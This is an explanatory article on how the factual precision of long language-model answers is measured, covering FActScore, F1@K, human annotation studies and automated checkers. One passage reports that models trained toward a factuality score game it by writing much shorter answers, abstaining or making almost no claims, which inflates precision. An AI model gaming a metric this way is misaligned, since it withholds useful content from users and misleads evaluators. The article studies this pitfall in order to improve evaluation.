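# Factual Precision of Long AI-Generated Answers Across Model Generations

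## What factual precision measures

Factual precision is the share of a text's statements that a trusted source confirms. It is the usual measure of accuracy for long answers from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can write a biography or a page of explanation on almost any subject, usually in fluent prose, but they often mix correct statements with wrong or invented ones. Researchers use factual precision to compare models, and the results depend a good deal on how they define a statement, a source and a complete answer.

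A single verdict of true or false is too coarse for a biography, though it suits a question with a one-word answer. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which set the pattern for most later work, gives an example of two generated texts. The source used to check them confirms 66.7% of the statements in one and 10% in the other, but both score zero if every part must be right. Judging each sentence separately is still too coarse, because ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and about 40% of the sentences mixed confirmed and unconfirmed material. A "partly true" label would cover those sentences, but annotators may disagree about when to use it.

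Min and colleagues checked atomic facts instead of whole sentences. An atomic fact, which many later papers call a claim, is a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1869 and won two Nobel Prizes" splits into three claims, about the place, the year and the prizes. The year is wrong, since Curie was born in 1867, so the sentence has a factual precision of two thirds.

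### What counts as supported

Checkers compare each claim with a knowledge source, such as Wikipedia or a set of search results. *FactCorrector* (2026), a paper on repairing faulty answers, defines a claim as supported if at least one passage in the source backs it beyond dispute. Every other claim is "not supported". That label covers both claims that the source contradicts and claims that it doesn't address, some of which are true.

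Claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts can far outnumber those it contradicts. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, had three people compare 320 claims from model answers with Google search results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted 2.8%. They were inconclusive for the remaining 42% or so, which Song and colleagues then merged with the contradicted claims into one unsupported class.

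The claim-level error rate, the share of claims that a checker judges wrong, equals one minus precision only if every unsupported claim counts as an error. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) reports contradicted and undecided claims separately. Of the claims that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made in its test, the reference texts supported 84.4%, contradicted 6.7% and left 8.9% undecided. The model's error rate is 6.7% if only contradicted claims count as errors, and 15.6% if undecided claims count too.

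Factual error also differs from what some researchers call hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves that word for output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the text the user supplied. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 may name Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Paris games, that answer is factually wrong, but it is not a hallucination by this definition. It still lowers factual precision, which depends only on the outside source.

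### The FActScore formula

For an answer y, Min and colleagues divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims. The score of a model M, called FActScore, is the mean of these shares:

f(y) = supported claims in y ÷ all claims in y

FActScore(M) = mean of f(y) over the prompts that M answers

Because the mean is taken over answers, a short answer counts as much as a long one. Suppose a model gives one answer with 1 of 2 claims supported and another with 45 of 50. The mean of 0.5 and 0.9 is 0.70. Pooling the claims instead gives 46 of 52 supported, or 0.88. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages over answers, while *Truth in Contrast* (2026) pools claims.

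The first of the formula's three assumptions is that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim. Min and colleagues chose biographies, checked against Wikipedia, partly because claims about dates, places and offices meet this condition fairly well. Historical explanations meet it less well. For example, Song and colleagues quote a statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. The statement loses its meaning when split into smaller claims, and historians could dispute it even when it is left whole.

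The formula also gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score no more than a wrong detail about a minor film role. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) instead gives different weights to the facts that an answer should include. A language model rates each of these facts from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for its importance to the topic, and the ratings become weights. The paper's precision score still weights all claims equally.

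Finally, the source must not contradict itself. Wikipedia mostly satisfies this condition, but Min and colleagues found that its material on the Indian producer Sajid Nadiadwala included a table listing one award for the film *Kick* and a sentence crediting the film with several. Giordano and Razniewski instruct their checking model to mark a claim as undecided when there is such a conflict.

FActScore averages only over prompts "that M answers", so it leaves out those where the model abstains, either by declining to answer or by replying that it does not know. A model can therefore raise its score by abstaining on obscure people, without knowing anything more. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows how large this effect can be, using figures from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. On that test, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% wrongly,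 and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. Among attempted questions, the newer model was right 46% of the time and the older one 24%, although the older one gave slightly more correct answers in total.

### Errors per claim and errors per answer

The response-level error rate is the share of answers with at least one wrong claim. It may matter more to a reader than the share of claims that are wrong, and it grows with answer length. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 64% of answers with 20 claims would contain an error, and so would 98% of answers with 80. Real errors probably cluster, since an early mistake tends to lead to later ones, and clustering lowers these percentages.

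Models can rank differently on the two rates. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart published with OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gives the share of incorrect claims as 12.7% for o3 and 12.9% for GPT-4o. But 22.0% of o3's answers contained a major incorrect claim, against 20.6% of GPT-4o's. The gaps are small, and part of the reason for the different ranking may be that o3 wrote more, with 7.7 correct claims per answer against 6.8 for GPT-4o. These response-level rates count only major errors, and would be higher for both models if they counted every error.

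### Recall and F1@K

Precision does not measure what an answer leaves out. Min and colleagues include a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate in nearly everything it states but omits how she returned to the line of succession and came to the throne. Factual recall would reflect these omissions, because it measures how many of the facts that should be in an answer are actually there, as a share of the total. But for most open questions, nobody can list all those facts.

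Wei and colleagues proposed a substitute in 2024. It replaces the list with a number K, which *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains as the number of supported claims up to which a user cares about recall. With S supported claims among T claims in all, the definitions are:

P = S ÷ T

R = the smaller of 1 and S ÷ K

F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that is low if either is low. In a hypothetical example with two answers to the same question, answer A contains 20 claims, 19 of them supported, so its precision is 0.95. Answer B contains 80 claims, 68 supported, so its precision is 0.85.

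| | Precision | Recall at K = 64 | F1@64 | Recall at K = 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (19 of 20) | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Answer B (68 of 80) | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Answer B scores far higher than answer A at K = 64, but A scores higher at K = 20. B's score is the same at both values because its 68 supported claims exceed both targets. When S is no greater than K, the formula simplifies to 2S ÷ (T + K), so A's score is 38 ÷ (20 + K), which drops below B's between K = 21 and K = 22. The answers themselves don't determine whether K should be above or below that point. A reader who wants a quick summary may prefer A, while one who is collecting material may accept B's 12 unsupported claims to get 49 more supported ones.

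Researchers set K in several ways. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims that the tested models produce in each subject area, so a model's score depends on which other models are tested. Bang and colleagues fix K at 32. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rescored one set of biographies with K set to the medians from different groups of models. The same model's answers scored 0.442 at K = 5 and 0.331 at K = 29. Jafari and colleagues object to the median in principle. They argue that the number of facts a good answer needs depends on the question and the detail requested, and cannot be inferred from how many claims current models tend to make.

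The alternative is to build an approximate list of the facts. Giordano and Razniewski collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents for each of 10,000 subjects and extracted about 110 reference facts per subject. They then asked models to list everything they knew about a sample of the subjects. GPT-5 Nano reached 92.8% precision and 8.9% recall, while the larger GPT-5.4 reached 84.4% precision and 26.4% recall. Recall here is measured only against facts from the collected documents, and they estimate that 20 documents contain only 55% of the information in 50.

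### Why true and false claims need separate counts

Precision is the share of a model's claims that are true. It can rise because the model states more true claims, fewer false ones, or fewer of both, as long as false claims fall by a larger proportion. *Truth in Contrast* contains an example of each. The researchers gave a model extra training on a single topic, using two training objectives labelled Full and CFE, and then had it write biographies in English and Hindi. The table shows average claims per biography; the unsupported column is the difference between the two columns before it.

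| Language and training | All claims | Supported | Unsupported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, no extra training | 11.72 | 3.22 | 8.50 | 27.5% |
| Hindi, CFE on animals | 13.12 | 4.86 | 8.26 | 37.0% |
| Hindi, Full on cities | 3.38 | 1.14 | 2.24 | 33.7% |
| English, no extra training | 12.74 | 5.26 | 7.48 | 41.3% |
| English, CFE on chemical elements | 11.56 | 5.20 | 6.36 | 45.0% |

Precision rose in all three trained versions. After CFE training on animals, the Hindi biographies had one and a half times as many supported claims as before and about as many unsupported ones. After training on chemical elements, the English biographies had about as many supported claims as before and about one fewer unsupported claim each. Full training on cities removed more than two thirds of all claims from the Hindi biographies, including almost two thirds of the supported ones, although precision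 alone would make this look like a clear improvement.

Extreme cases occur when developers train a model towards such a score. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, point out that an answer with one correct fact gets the same perfect precision as an answer with 50, and is far easier to produce. In their experiments, a model rewarded only for factuality learned to write much shorter answers. Amatya and colleagues retrained a small open model with each of five published methods for improving factuality. FAITH gave the highest precision on biographies, 0.374 compared with 0.351 for the original model. But its biographies averaged three words and 0.4 supported claims, while the original model's averaged 12 supported claims. On a second set of prompts, the FAITH model often made no claims. Its precision there was 0.101 if those answers are scored as zero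 and 0.781 if they are left out.

Word count is a poor guide to how much an answer conveys, since a model can add words by inventing things. Chen and colleagues therefore measure detail by the number of correct facts. That count can also mislead, because correct facts may be irrelevant to the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version of their model described him as an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

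Min and colleagues advised researchers to report the abstention rate and the average number of claims with every FActScore. Three years later, Amatya and colleagues still asked for both, along with scores that discount irrelevant claims. Readers can use precision and the average number of claims per answer to estimate how many supported and unsupported claims a typical answer contains.

### Larger models and newer models

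In the claim "better models make fewer errors", "better" can mean larger or newer. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. A family is one developer's line of models, and a generation is one release in that line. A new generation may differ from the last in size, training data and training method all at once.

Bang and colleagues tested Meta's Llama models on questions drawn from Wikipedia, and the results separate the effect of model size from that of model generation fairly cleanly. Within Llama 3.1, going from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters raised precision from 53.7% to 56.9% and recall at K = 32 from 66.3% to 74.4%. At 70 billion parameters, going from Llama 3.1 to the newer Llama 3.3 lowered precision slightly, to 52.4%, but raised recall to 75.5% and cut refusals from 13.5% of prompts to 0.7%. F1@32 rose from 56.2% to 60.0% despite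 the lower precision.

Comparisons of this kind require published model sizes. Giordano and Razniewski note that the developers of closed models do not disclose them, so a test of successive GPT releases can measure the change between generations but not how much of it comes from size.

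## Studies in which people checked every claim

The most direct way to measure factual precision is to pay people to look up each claim in an answer. The work is slow, so few studies have done it on a large scale. Min and colleagues did it for about 500 biographies in 2023, when they introduced FActScore. In 2025, researchers at Meta had people check sentences from six newer models.

### The FActScore biographies

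Min and colleagues used Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, to pick 183 people with Wikipedia pages. They sorted candidates into 20 groups, by five levels of prominence and four regions of the world, and sampled evenly across the groups. Prominence was the number of times Wikipedia mentions a person or the number of views the person's page gets, whichever was larger. They labeled people with a count below 100 "very rare" and those with 100,000 or more "very frequent".

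Each of three systems then received the prompt "Tell me a bio of", followed by a name. InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both from OpenAI, answered without a search engine, while PerplexityAI combined a language model with one. InstructGPT also drafted the lists of atomic facts. Annotators corrected these drafts, splitting facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%.

A separate group of annotators compared each fact with English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. They were freelancers who listed fact-checking as their expertise and had passed a two-hour test. They earned $15 to $25 an hour, which brought the cost to about $4 per biography.

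Annotators marked a fact as "irrelevant" if it had nothing to do with the person or only elaborated on an unsupported fact. For example, Wikipedia did not support a claim that Ylona Garcia had appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, so they marked the next fact, that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show, as irrelevant. Irrelevant facts lower the FActScore just as unsupported ones do.

The table shows the share of facts in each system's biographies that received each of the three labels, excluding abstentions. The agreement rates come from the 10% of the data that two people labelled.

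| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Supported (FActScore) | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Not supported | 43% | 32% | 12% |
| Irrelevant | 14% | 10% | 16% |
| Agreement between annotators | 96% | 90% | 88% |

The systems with higher precision also wrote more. Multiplying average precision by the average number of facts gives roughly 11 supported facts per biography for InstructGPT, 20 for ChatGPT and 29 for PerplexityAI. The number of remaining facts changed much less, from about 15 to 14 to 12. ChatGPT's advantage over InstructGPT therefore came mostly from stating more supported facts.

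Part of that advantage probably also came from abstaining. ChatGPT declined to write biographies of 14% of the people, and InstructGPT declined for 0.5%. If an abstention counts as a biography with no supported facts, ChatGPT's score falls to 50.0% and InstructGPT's to 42.3%, which halves the gap. Min and colleagues date both models to November 2022, so the gap is not a difference between generations.

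The treatment of irrelevant facts matters most for PerplexityAI, which often copied search results whether or not they concerned the person. About a quarter of its biographies contained an irrelevant sentence, compared with about 1% for the other two systems. Leaving out irrelevant facts raises precision to about 85% for PerplexityAI, 65% for ChatGPT and 49% for InstructGPT.

### Rarer people and later facts

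All three systems were less accurate about less prominent people. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most prominent group to 16% for the least prominent. PerplexityAI's precision fell by half, even though it could search the web and every person in the sample had a Wikipedia page. Earlier research on short questions found that models given retrieved text did about as well on obscure subjects as on famous ones. The results may differ because finding the right page can be enough to answer a single question, while a biography needs dozens of correct details.

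The overall scores therefore depend on who is in the sample. Min and colleagues gave each level of prominence equal weight, so obscure people probably make up a larger share of their sample than of the people users usually ask about. If the sample had included only very prominent people, ChatGPT would have scored close to 80% instead of 58.3%.

Precision was also lower towards the end of a biography for all three systems. Min and colleagues suggest that openings tend to contain facts that appear often in training texts, such as nationality and profession, and that early mistakes lead to later ones. Their scoring rule probably strengthens the pattern, because facts that elaborate on an unsupported fact count against the score and must come after that fact. Tests with one-word answers miss these errors, so a model that does well on such tests may still write an unreliable biography.

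### What "not supported" covered

Min and colleagues sorted 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts by hand to see what had gone wrong.

| Reason for the label | Facts (of 30) |
|---|---|
| A sentence in Wikipedia contradicts the fact | 13 |
| Wikipedia does not mention something that it should if the fact were true | 7 |
| The statement is subjective | 5 |
| The annotator made a mistake | 3 |
| The statement is irrelevant to the person | 1 |
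| Wikipedia contradicts itself | 1 |

Fewer than half of the errors were the plainest kind of contradiction, such as a biography that named Eric Hacker a baseball league's Pitcher of the Year when Wikipedia listed him as Pitcher of the Week. When Wikipedia did not address a claim directly, the researchers had to infer an error. They concluded that Julia Faye had not appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra* because her page did not mention the film and the film's page did not mention her. Such omissions are fairly good evidence against a film credit. They are weaker evidence against another claim in the same category, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, because an encyclopedia could easily leave that out.

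The subjective statements included praise for the actor Chadwick Boseman that PerplexityAI had copied from a journalist quoted in Wikipedia. The annotators' mistakes typically involved facts that Wikipedia mentions outside the person's own page. PerplexityAI gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so the citations did not help to tell the two apart.

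Min and colleagues checked 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported facts about rare or very rare people against the whole web to find out how many were true but missing from Wikipedia. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. If 10% of all ChatGPT's unsupported facts were true, its precision would rise by about three percentage points, much less than the differences between the three systems.

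Min and colleagues attribute about 70% of the disagreements between two annotators to debatable claims and 21% to mistakes. One debatable claim was that Gerhard Fischer is an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia page describes him as one, but according to the text, Alexander Graham Bell had invented the metal detector decades before Fischer patented his.

### FACTORY

By 2025, leading models had a precision of around 90% on some existing long-answer prompt sets, which made them hard to tell apart. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built a harder set, *FACTORY*, and had people check both the prompts and the answers.

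The first steps were automatic. For each title in Wikipedia, the researchers retrieved passages from MassiveDS, a large collection of texts, and had a language model write questions from them. They dropped questions that models judged unanswerable from the passages. Meta's Llama models then answered the rest, and the researchers kept only questions whose answers scored below 60% for precision, as measured by software.

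Next, 39 people reviewed the remaining questions, spending about five minutes on each. A question had to be factual, make sense without further context and have an answer in trustworthy public sources. The expected answer also had to be safe and stay the same over time. The reviewers edited or rejected about 20% of the questions, and 10,156 remained. One was about the challenges Benni McCarthy faced in his first seasons as head coach of Cape Town City FC and how the team performed in league and cup competitions. The researchers also selected a "hard" split of 421 prompts, on which some of the Claude and GPT models they tested had a precision of around 50%.

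Older prompt sets contain faults that such a review would catch. LongFact, which Wei and colleagues generated automatically in 2024, asks about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which was signed in 1494, before the country existed. In FactBench, 16% of the hard prompts contain words such as "best" or "top" that call for an opinion. A model can score lower on precision on such a prompt just because no source can settle the question.

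The six models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Llama 4 Maverick. With every prompt, each model received 20 passages from MassiveDS and an instruction to give as many specific details as possible. For each model and prompt set, people checked 100 randomly chosen sentences. Software split the sentences into claims, which the 25 annotators could correct before searching online for evidence. Checking a sentence took about 12 minutes, so checking all 2,400 sentences from the six models and four prompt sets would take about 480 hours.

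| Prompt set | Typical precision of the six models |
|---|---|
| LongFact | about 90% |
| FactBench, hard prompts | about 85% |
| FACTORY | about 75% |
| FACTORY, hard split | about 60% |

Chen, Li and colleagues show each model's result only as a bar in a chart, and their text gives just these approximate levels. They do not report how often annotators agreed. With 100 sentences per model, gaps of a few points between models could easily be due to chance.

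The selection of prompts also affects the ranking. The researchers first kept questions that Llama models answered badly, then chose the hard prompts from these because Claude and GPT models did badly on them. They don't mention using Gemini, DeepSeek or Qwen models in either filter, so the hard split may favour those models. Because the prompts were selected for difficulty, 60% is not an estimate of how accurate these models are on ordinary questions.

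The abstract of *FACTORY* calls the other 40% or so of claims on the hard split "not factual", which overstates the evidence. Annotators could mark a claim as supported, unsupported or inconclusive, and the introduction says only that people found no support online for these claims. Many of them may have been inconclusive rather than contradicted, as most of the unsupported claims were in the test by Song and colleagues.

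In a further experiment, Chen, Li and colleagues replaced each of 100 hard prompts with about two simple questions about the names it contained. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered without retrieved passages, and software scored the answers. Precision was substantially higher on the simple questions than on the original prompts, but still low compared with older prompt sets. The original prompts seem to be hard partly because the models lacked basic knowledge of many of the subjects, which fits the low scores for rare people in 2023, and partly because the prompts asked for specific details.

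### Why the two studies do not form a time series

The studies can't show how much factual precision changed between 2023 and 2025, because they have no model in common and differ in almost every part of the test. ChatGPT scored 58% in 2023, and the models of 2025 scored about 60% on FACTORY's hard split, which would suggest almost no progress in two years. Comparing ChatGPT's score with the 90% on LongFact would instead suggest that the share of unsupported claims had fallen by three quarters.

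The choice of prompts alone could produce either result. Min and colleagues chose people without regard to how well models could describe them, whereas Chen, Li and colleagues looked for questions on which models failed. The 2025 models also all received relevant passages, while ChatGPT had to rely on memory. PerplexityAI, which scored 71.5%, is a closer match to the 2025 models in this respect.

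The rules for judging claims also differed. A true fact that was missing from Wikipedia counted as unsupported in 2023, but annotators in 2025 could accept evidence from anywhere online. The FACTORY labels also had no category for irrelevant facts. Excluding irrelevant facts from the 2023 results raises PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to about 85%, the same level as the 2025 models on FactBench's hard prompts. To measure progress, researchers would have to give older and newer models the same prompts and judge the answers by the same rules.

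### How reliable human labels are

Researchers usually check human labels by measuring how often annotators agree, but the raw rate can make the labels look more reliable than they are. When most claims are supported, two people will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Two people who labelled PerplexityAI's facts at random, in the proportions that Min and colleagues found, would agree about 55% of the time. If the reported 88% agreement covers all three labels, it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.73.

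More recent checks found similar or lower agreement between annotators. For *Truth in Contrast*, two of the researchers used the web to label 109 claims from English biographies. They agreed on 88.1% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.73. In an audit by Amatya and colleagues, two annotators judged claims using only the evidence they were given. They agreed on 78% to 84% of the claims across three comparisons, with kappas from 0.50 to 0.64.

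Two people can also agree on a wrong label. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested for wrong labels by hiding claims with known answers among sentences from AI-written research reports. PhD students checked reports in their own specialities, knowing that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. They judged only 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims correctly. Since 120 of these claims contained planted errors, the students must have missed at least 33 of the errors.

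The students then reviewed their labels in three more rounds, each time seeing the verdict and reasoning of a stronger software checker. By the end they were right on 90.9% of the hidden claims. Some of the gain may have come from looking at the same claims again. When the students had been right and the software was wrong, they kept their own answer in more than four cases out of five, so they were not just copying the software.

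Huang and colleagues spent more than 400 expert-hours on 20 research reports. A single claim in such a report can take hours to check because the evidence may be spread over several papers, while checking a birthplace usually takes one look at a page. Leaving out the planted errors, 27.0% of the claims in their test set were unsupported, in reports from 2025 systems such as OpenAI's Deep Research. The share for whole reports may well be lower, because the researchers deliberately picked important and risky claims to check. These results are a reason for caution about specialist material, but they don't necessarily apply to biographies.

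### Human checks published in 2026

No published study seems to have repeated the FActScore exercise with models released in 2026. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues used a similar method in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026). Three professional annotators labeled all 1,913 claims in 170 Japanese answers to questions about misleading social media posts. But the answers came from eleven models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the study does not compare the models' accuracy.

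The annotators found 48.6% of the claims supported and 13.1% refuted. They did not have enough information to judge 29.2%, and the remaining 9.1% were uncheckable statements, such as value judgements. Among claims with a clear verdict, about one in five was wrong. If claims without enough information also count as errors, the error rate among checkable claims is 47%. The difference between the two rates is large partly because annotators could use at most ten web pages per claim, all from a list of approved sites.

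Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three independent judgements. In the FActScore study by Min and colleagues, where one person labelled most of the data, the cost was 10 to 15 cents per fact. Checking the roughly 17,000 facts in the FActScore biographies would have cost nearly $130,000 at Niwa and colleagues' rate. Even at their own lower rate, Min and colleagues estimated that checking 6,500 more biographies by hand would cost $26,000, and they used software instead.

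People now often check only a sample of the labels that software produces. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system whose software accepted 14,274 claims as correct. Experts reviewed 100 of these without knowing the software's verdicts and found five errors. One answer gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170.

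The researchers sampled extra claims that a second software judge had disputed. Of those, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of claims chosen at random. After correcting for the extra disputed claims, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. The experts saw only accepted claims, so their review does not measure how many correct claims the software rejected.

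## How software extracts and checks claims

Checking claims by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers usually use software that itself runs on language models. Most systems follow the same six steps. They split the answer into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, drop claims not worth checking, retrieve evidence, judge each remaining claim, and turn the verdicts into a score. They differ mainly in which steps they skip or merge and in how much they search.

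### One paragraph through the six steps

Suppose that a model answers the question "Who was Marie Curie?" like this:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1869. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband, Pierre, and Henri Becquerel. Her story is an inspiration to every young scientist. She died in 1934 because she had worked with radium for decades.

Software normally splits such a text into sentences and has a language model list the claims in each one. The number of claims depends on how much information each may contain. Min and colleagues want one piece of information per claim. Song and colleagues want a single event or state, together with the details that identify it, such as time and place, so they treat "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as one claim. The table shows both rules applied to the sample by hand.

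| Sentence | Fine split | Coarse split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.<br>Marie Curie was born in 1869. | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1869. |
| 2 | She won a Nobel Prize in Physics.<br>She won it in 1903.<br>She shared it with Pierre.<br>Pierre was her husband.<br>She shared it with Henri Becquerel. | She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre and Henri Becquerel.<br>Pierre was her husband. |
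| 3 | Her story is an inspiration to every young scientist. | Her story is an inspiration to every young scientist. |
| 4 | She died in 1934.<br>She had worked with radium for decades. | She died in 1934 because she had worked with radium for decades. |

The fine split gives ten claims and the coarse split five. Smaller claims make errors easier to locate, since they separate Curie's correct birthplace from her incorrect year of birth. But the fine split drops the word "because", so it loses the claim that radium killed her. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a sentence about the flag of the Japanese empress becomes three claims, about its chrysanthemum, white background and square shape. The sentence also describes the design as smaller than a similar one, but none of the claims includes that.

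Next, a model rewrites claims so that a web search can find evidence about them. For example, it changes "She died in 1934" to "Marie Curie died in 1934". This step can introduce errors. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, quote an answer that included unpredictable weather, which could bring sudden rainstorms, among the challenges of navigating a rainforest. One extractor turned this into the claim that navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms. The checker marked that claim as unsupported, although the original statement was reasonable.

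The third sentence of the sample is an opinion, which a system can either drop or check like any other claim. If the system checks it, the opinion will probably count as unsupported, and the model will lose points for a harmless remark. Some systems also drop claims that are irrelevant to the question. The claim that Pierre was Curie's husband is borderline relevant to the question of who she was, and the sample keeps it.

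The system then searches for evidence on each remaining claim. The judging model can reject 1869 as Curie's year of birth from a short extract. Under the coarse split it must reject the whole claim about her birth, because Song and colleagues count a claim as supported only if the evidence supports every part of it. The claim about radium is harder to judge, because Curie's death is usually attributed to radiation, but some of her exposure came from X-ray equipment she used during the First World War. A strict judge would probably mark the claim as unsupported, and the scores below count it that way.

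| Choices | Claims | Supported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine split, opinion kept | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Fine split, opinion dropped | 9 | 8 | 89% |
| Fine split, opinion dropped, "because" restored as a claim | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Coarse split, opinion dropped | 4 | 2 | 50% |

The same paragraph, checked against the same evidence, can therefore score anywhere from 50% to 89%. None of these choices is unreasonable.

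Papers that report F1@K can also differ in the last step. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of extracted claims, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, which is an easier target. As printed, the recall formulas in Huang and Chen's *FACTALIGN* (2024) and in Rajendhran and colleagues' paper count all claims, including unsupported ones. For an answer with ten claims, two of them supported, F1@10 is 0.20 if recall counts only supported claims and 0.33 if it counts all ten.

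### Checking against Wikipedia: FActScore and OpenFActScore

The FActScore estimator, which Min and colleagues built for biographies, skips two of the six steps. It does not rewrite claims, because the subject of each biography is already known and the software can search Wikipedia with that person's name alongside the claim. It also does not drop any claims, although the human annotators in the same study could label claims as irrelevant. Simple rules remove answers in which the model declined to write a biography.

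InstructGPT splits each sentence into claims, guided by worked examples of similar sentences. A search model then finds the five most relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim. The software puts these passages into a prompt, followed by the claim and the question "True or False?" When ChatGPT checks the claim, the software takes whichever of the two words appears first in the reply as the verdict.

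A second version uses a small LLaMA model from Meta as the judge and adds another test, which hides each word or part of a word in the claim in turn and has a separate model estimate how likely the hidden text is. The claim passes this test if the average likelihood is high enough. A claim must pass both tests to be accepted, because LLaMA alone accepted too many claims by InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Min and colleagues advise running both versions on any new model and reporting how well they agree.

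Both versions still need InstructGPT for the splitting, and the original LLaMA weights are now hard to obtain. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rewrote the code to work with any model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts downloadable models. They tried four models in each role and chose Olmo for splitting and Google's Gemma for judging. Gemma's claims were slightly closer in meaning to the human-edited ones, with a similarity of 0.867 against 0.864 for Olmo, but Olmo's training data and methods are public. But the similarity measure compares each claim the software produced with the closest human one, so a model that left out half the facts could still do well.

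Lage and Ostermann then rescored biographies by ten models that Min and colleagues had released. The table shows the scores of four of them.

| Model that wrote the biographies | FActScore, ChatGPT as judge | FActScore, LLaMA with second test | OpenFActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 50.1 |
| ChatGPT | 71.6 | 60.4 | 46.5 |
| InstructGPT | 52.8 | 41.7 | 35.9 |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3 | 16.3 | 9.2 |

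OpenFActScore ranked all ten models in the same order as the estimator with ChatGPT as judge. The LLaMA version differed only by ranking ChatGPT just ahead of GPT-4. But GPT-4's score was 23 points lower in the last column than in the first for the same biographies.

### Searching the web repeatedly: SAFE

A biography can be checked against its subject's Wikipedia page, but there is no obvious page for checking an answer about castle interiors or theories of knowledge. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues designed in 2024 for questions on a wider range of subjects, searches Google instead. It splits sentences into claims with a prompt adapted from FActScore's. For each claim, it then makes one model call to rewrite the claim and another to decide whether it is relevant to the question.

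SAFE checks a claim through a series of searches. According to *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a query, receives the results, and uses everything found so far to write the next query. After a set number of rounds, a final call judges the claim. For the sample paragraph, one search might establish which illness killed Curie, and the next might look into its cause.

All these calls make SAFE slow. Song and colleagues needed 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another with GPT-4. The fixed instructions for rewriting claims and checking their relevance cost about $1.70 per 100 claims, excluding the text of the claims.

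The relevance check may also do more harm than good. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction on five texts, the check removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. One of these relevant claims gave the construction dates of Castello Maniace in Sicily, which a writer had mentioned in reply to a question about especially beautiful castles. The other removed items were tautologies or not claims at all, so the check did catch some material that the splitting step should not have produced.

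Huang and Chen built a cheaper version to produce training data and test their models. It uses GPT-3.5 Turbo and searches a December 2021 copy of Wikipedia at most twice per claim. They estimate that each evaluation run costs $25. In a preliminary comparison, its counts per answer correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. The weaker correlation for unsupported claims is unsurprising, since a fact that is on the web but not in Wikipedia would be marked as supported only by SAFE.

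### Choosing and repairing claims: VeriScore and VeriFact

Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to extract only claims that a reliable source could confirm or refute. Its prompt excludes opinions, advice, hypotheticals and fiction. The extracting model works on one sentence at a time but sees up to three sentences before it, one after it, and the user's question. This context lets it replace pronouns as it extracts, and VeriScore needs no separate steps to rewrite claims or check their relevance. VeriScore then submits each claim to Google as a single query and gives the judge the titles and snippets of up to ten results.

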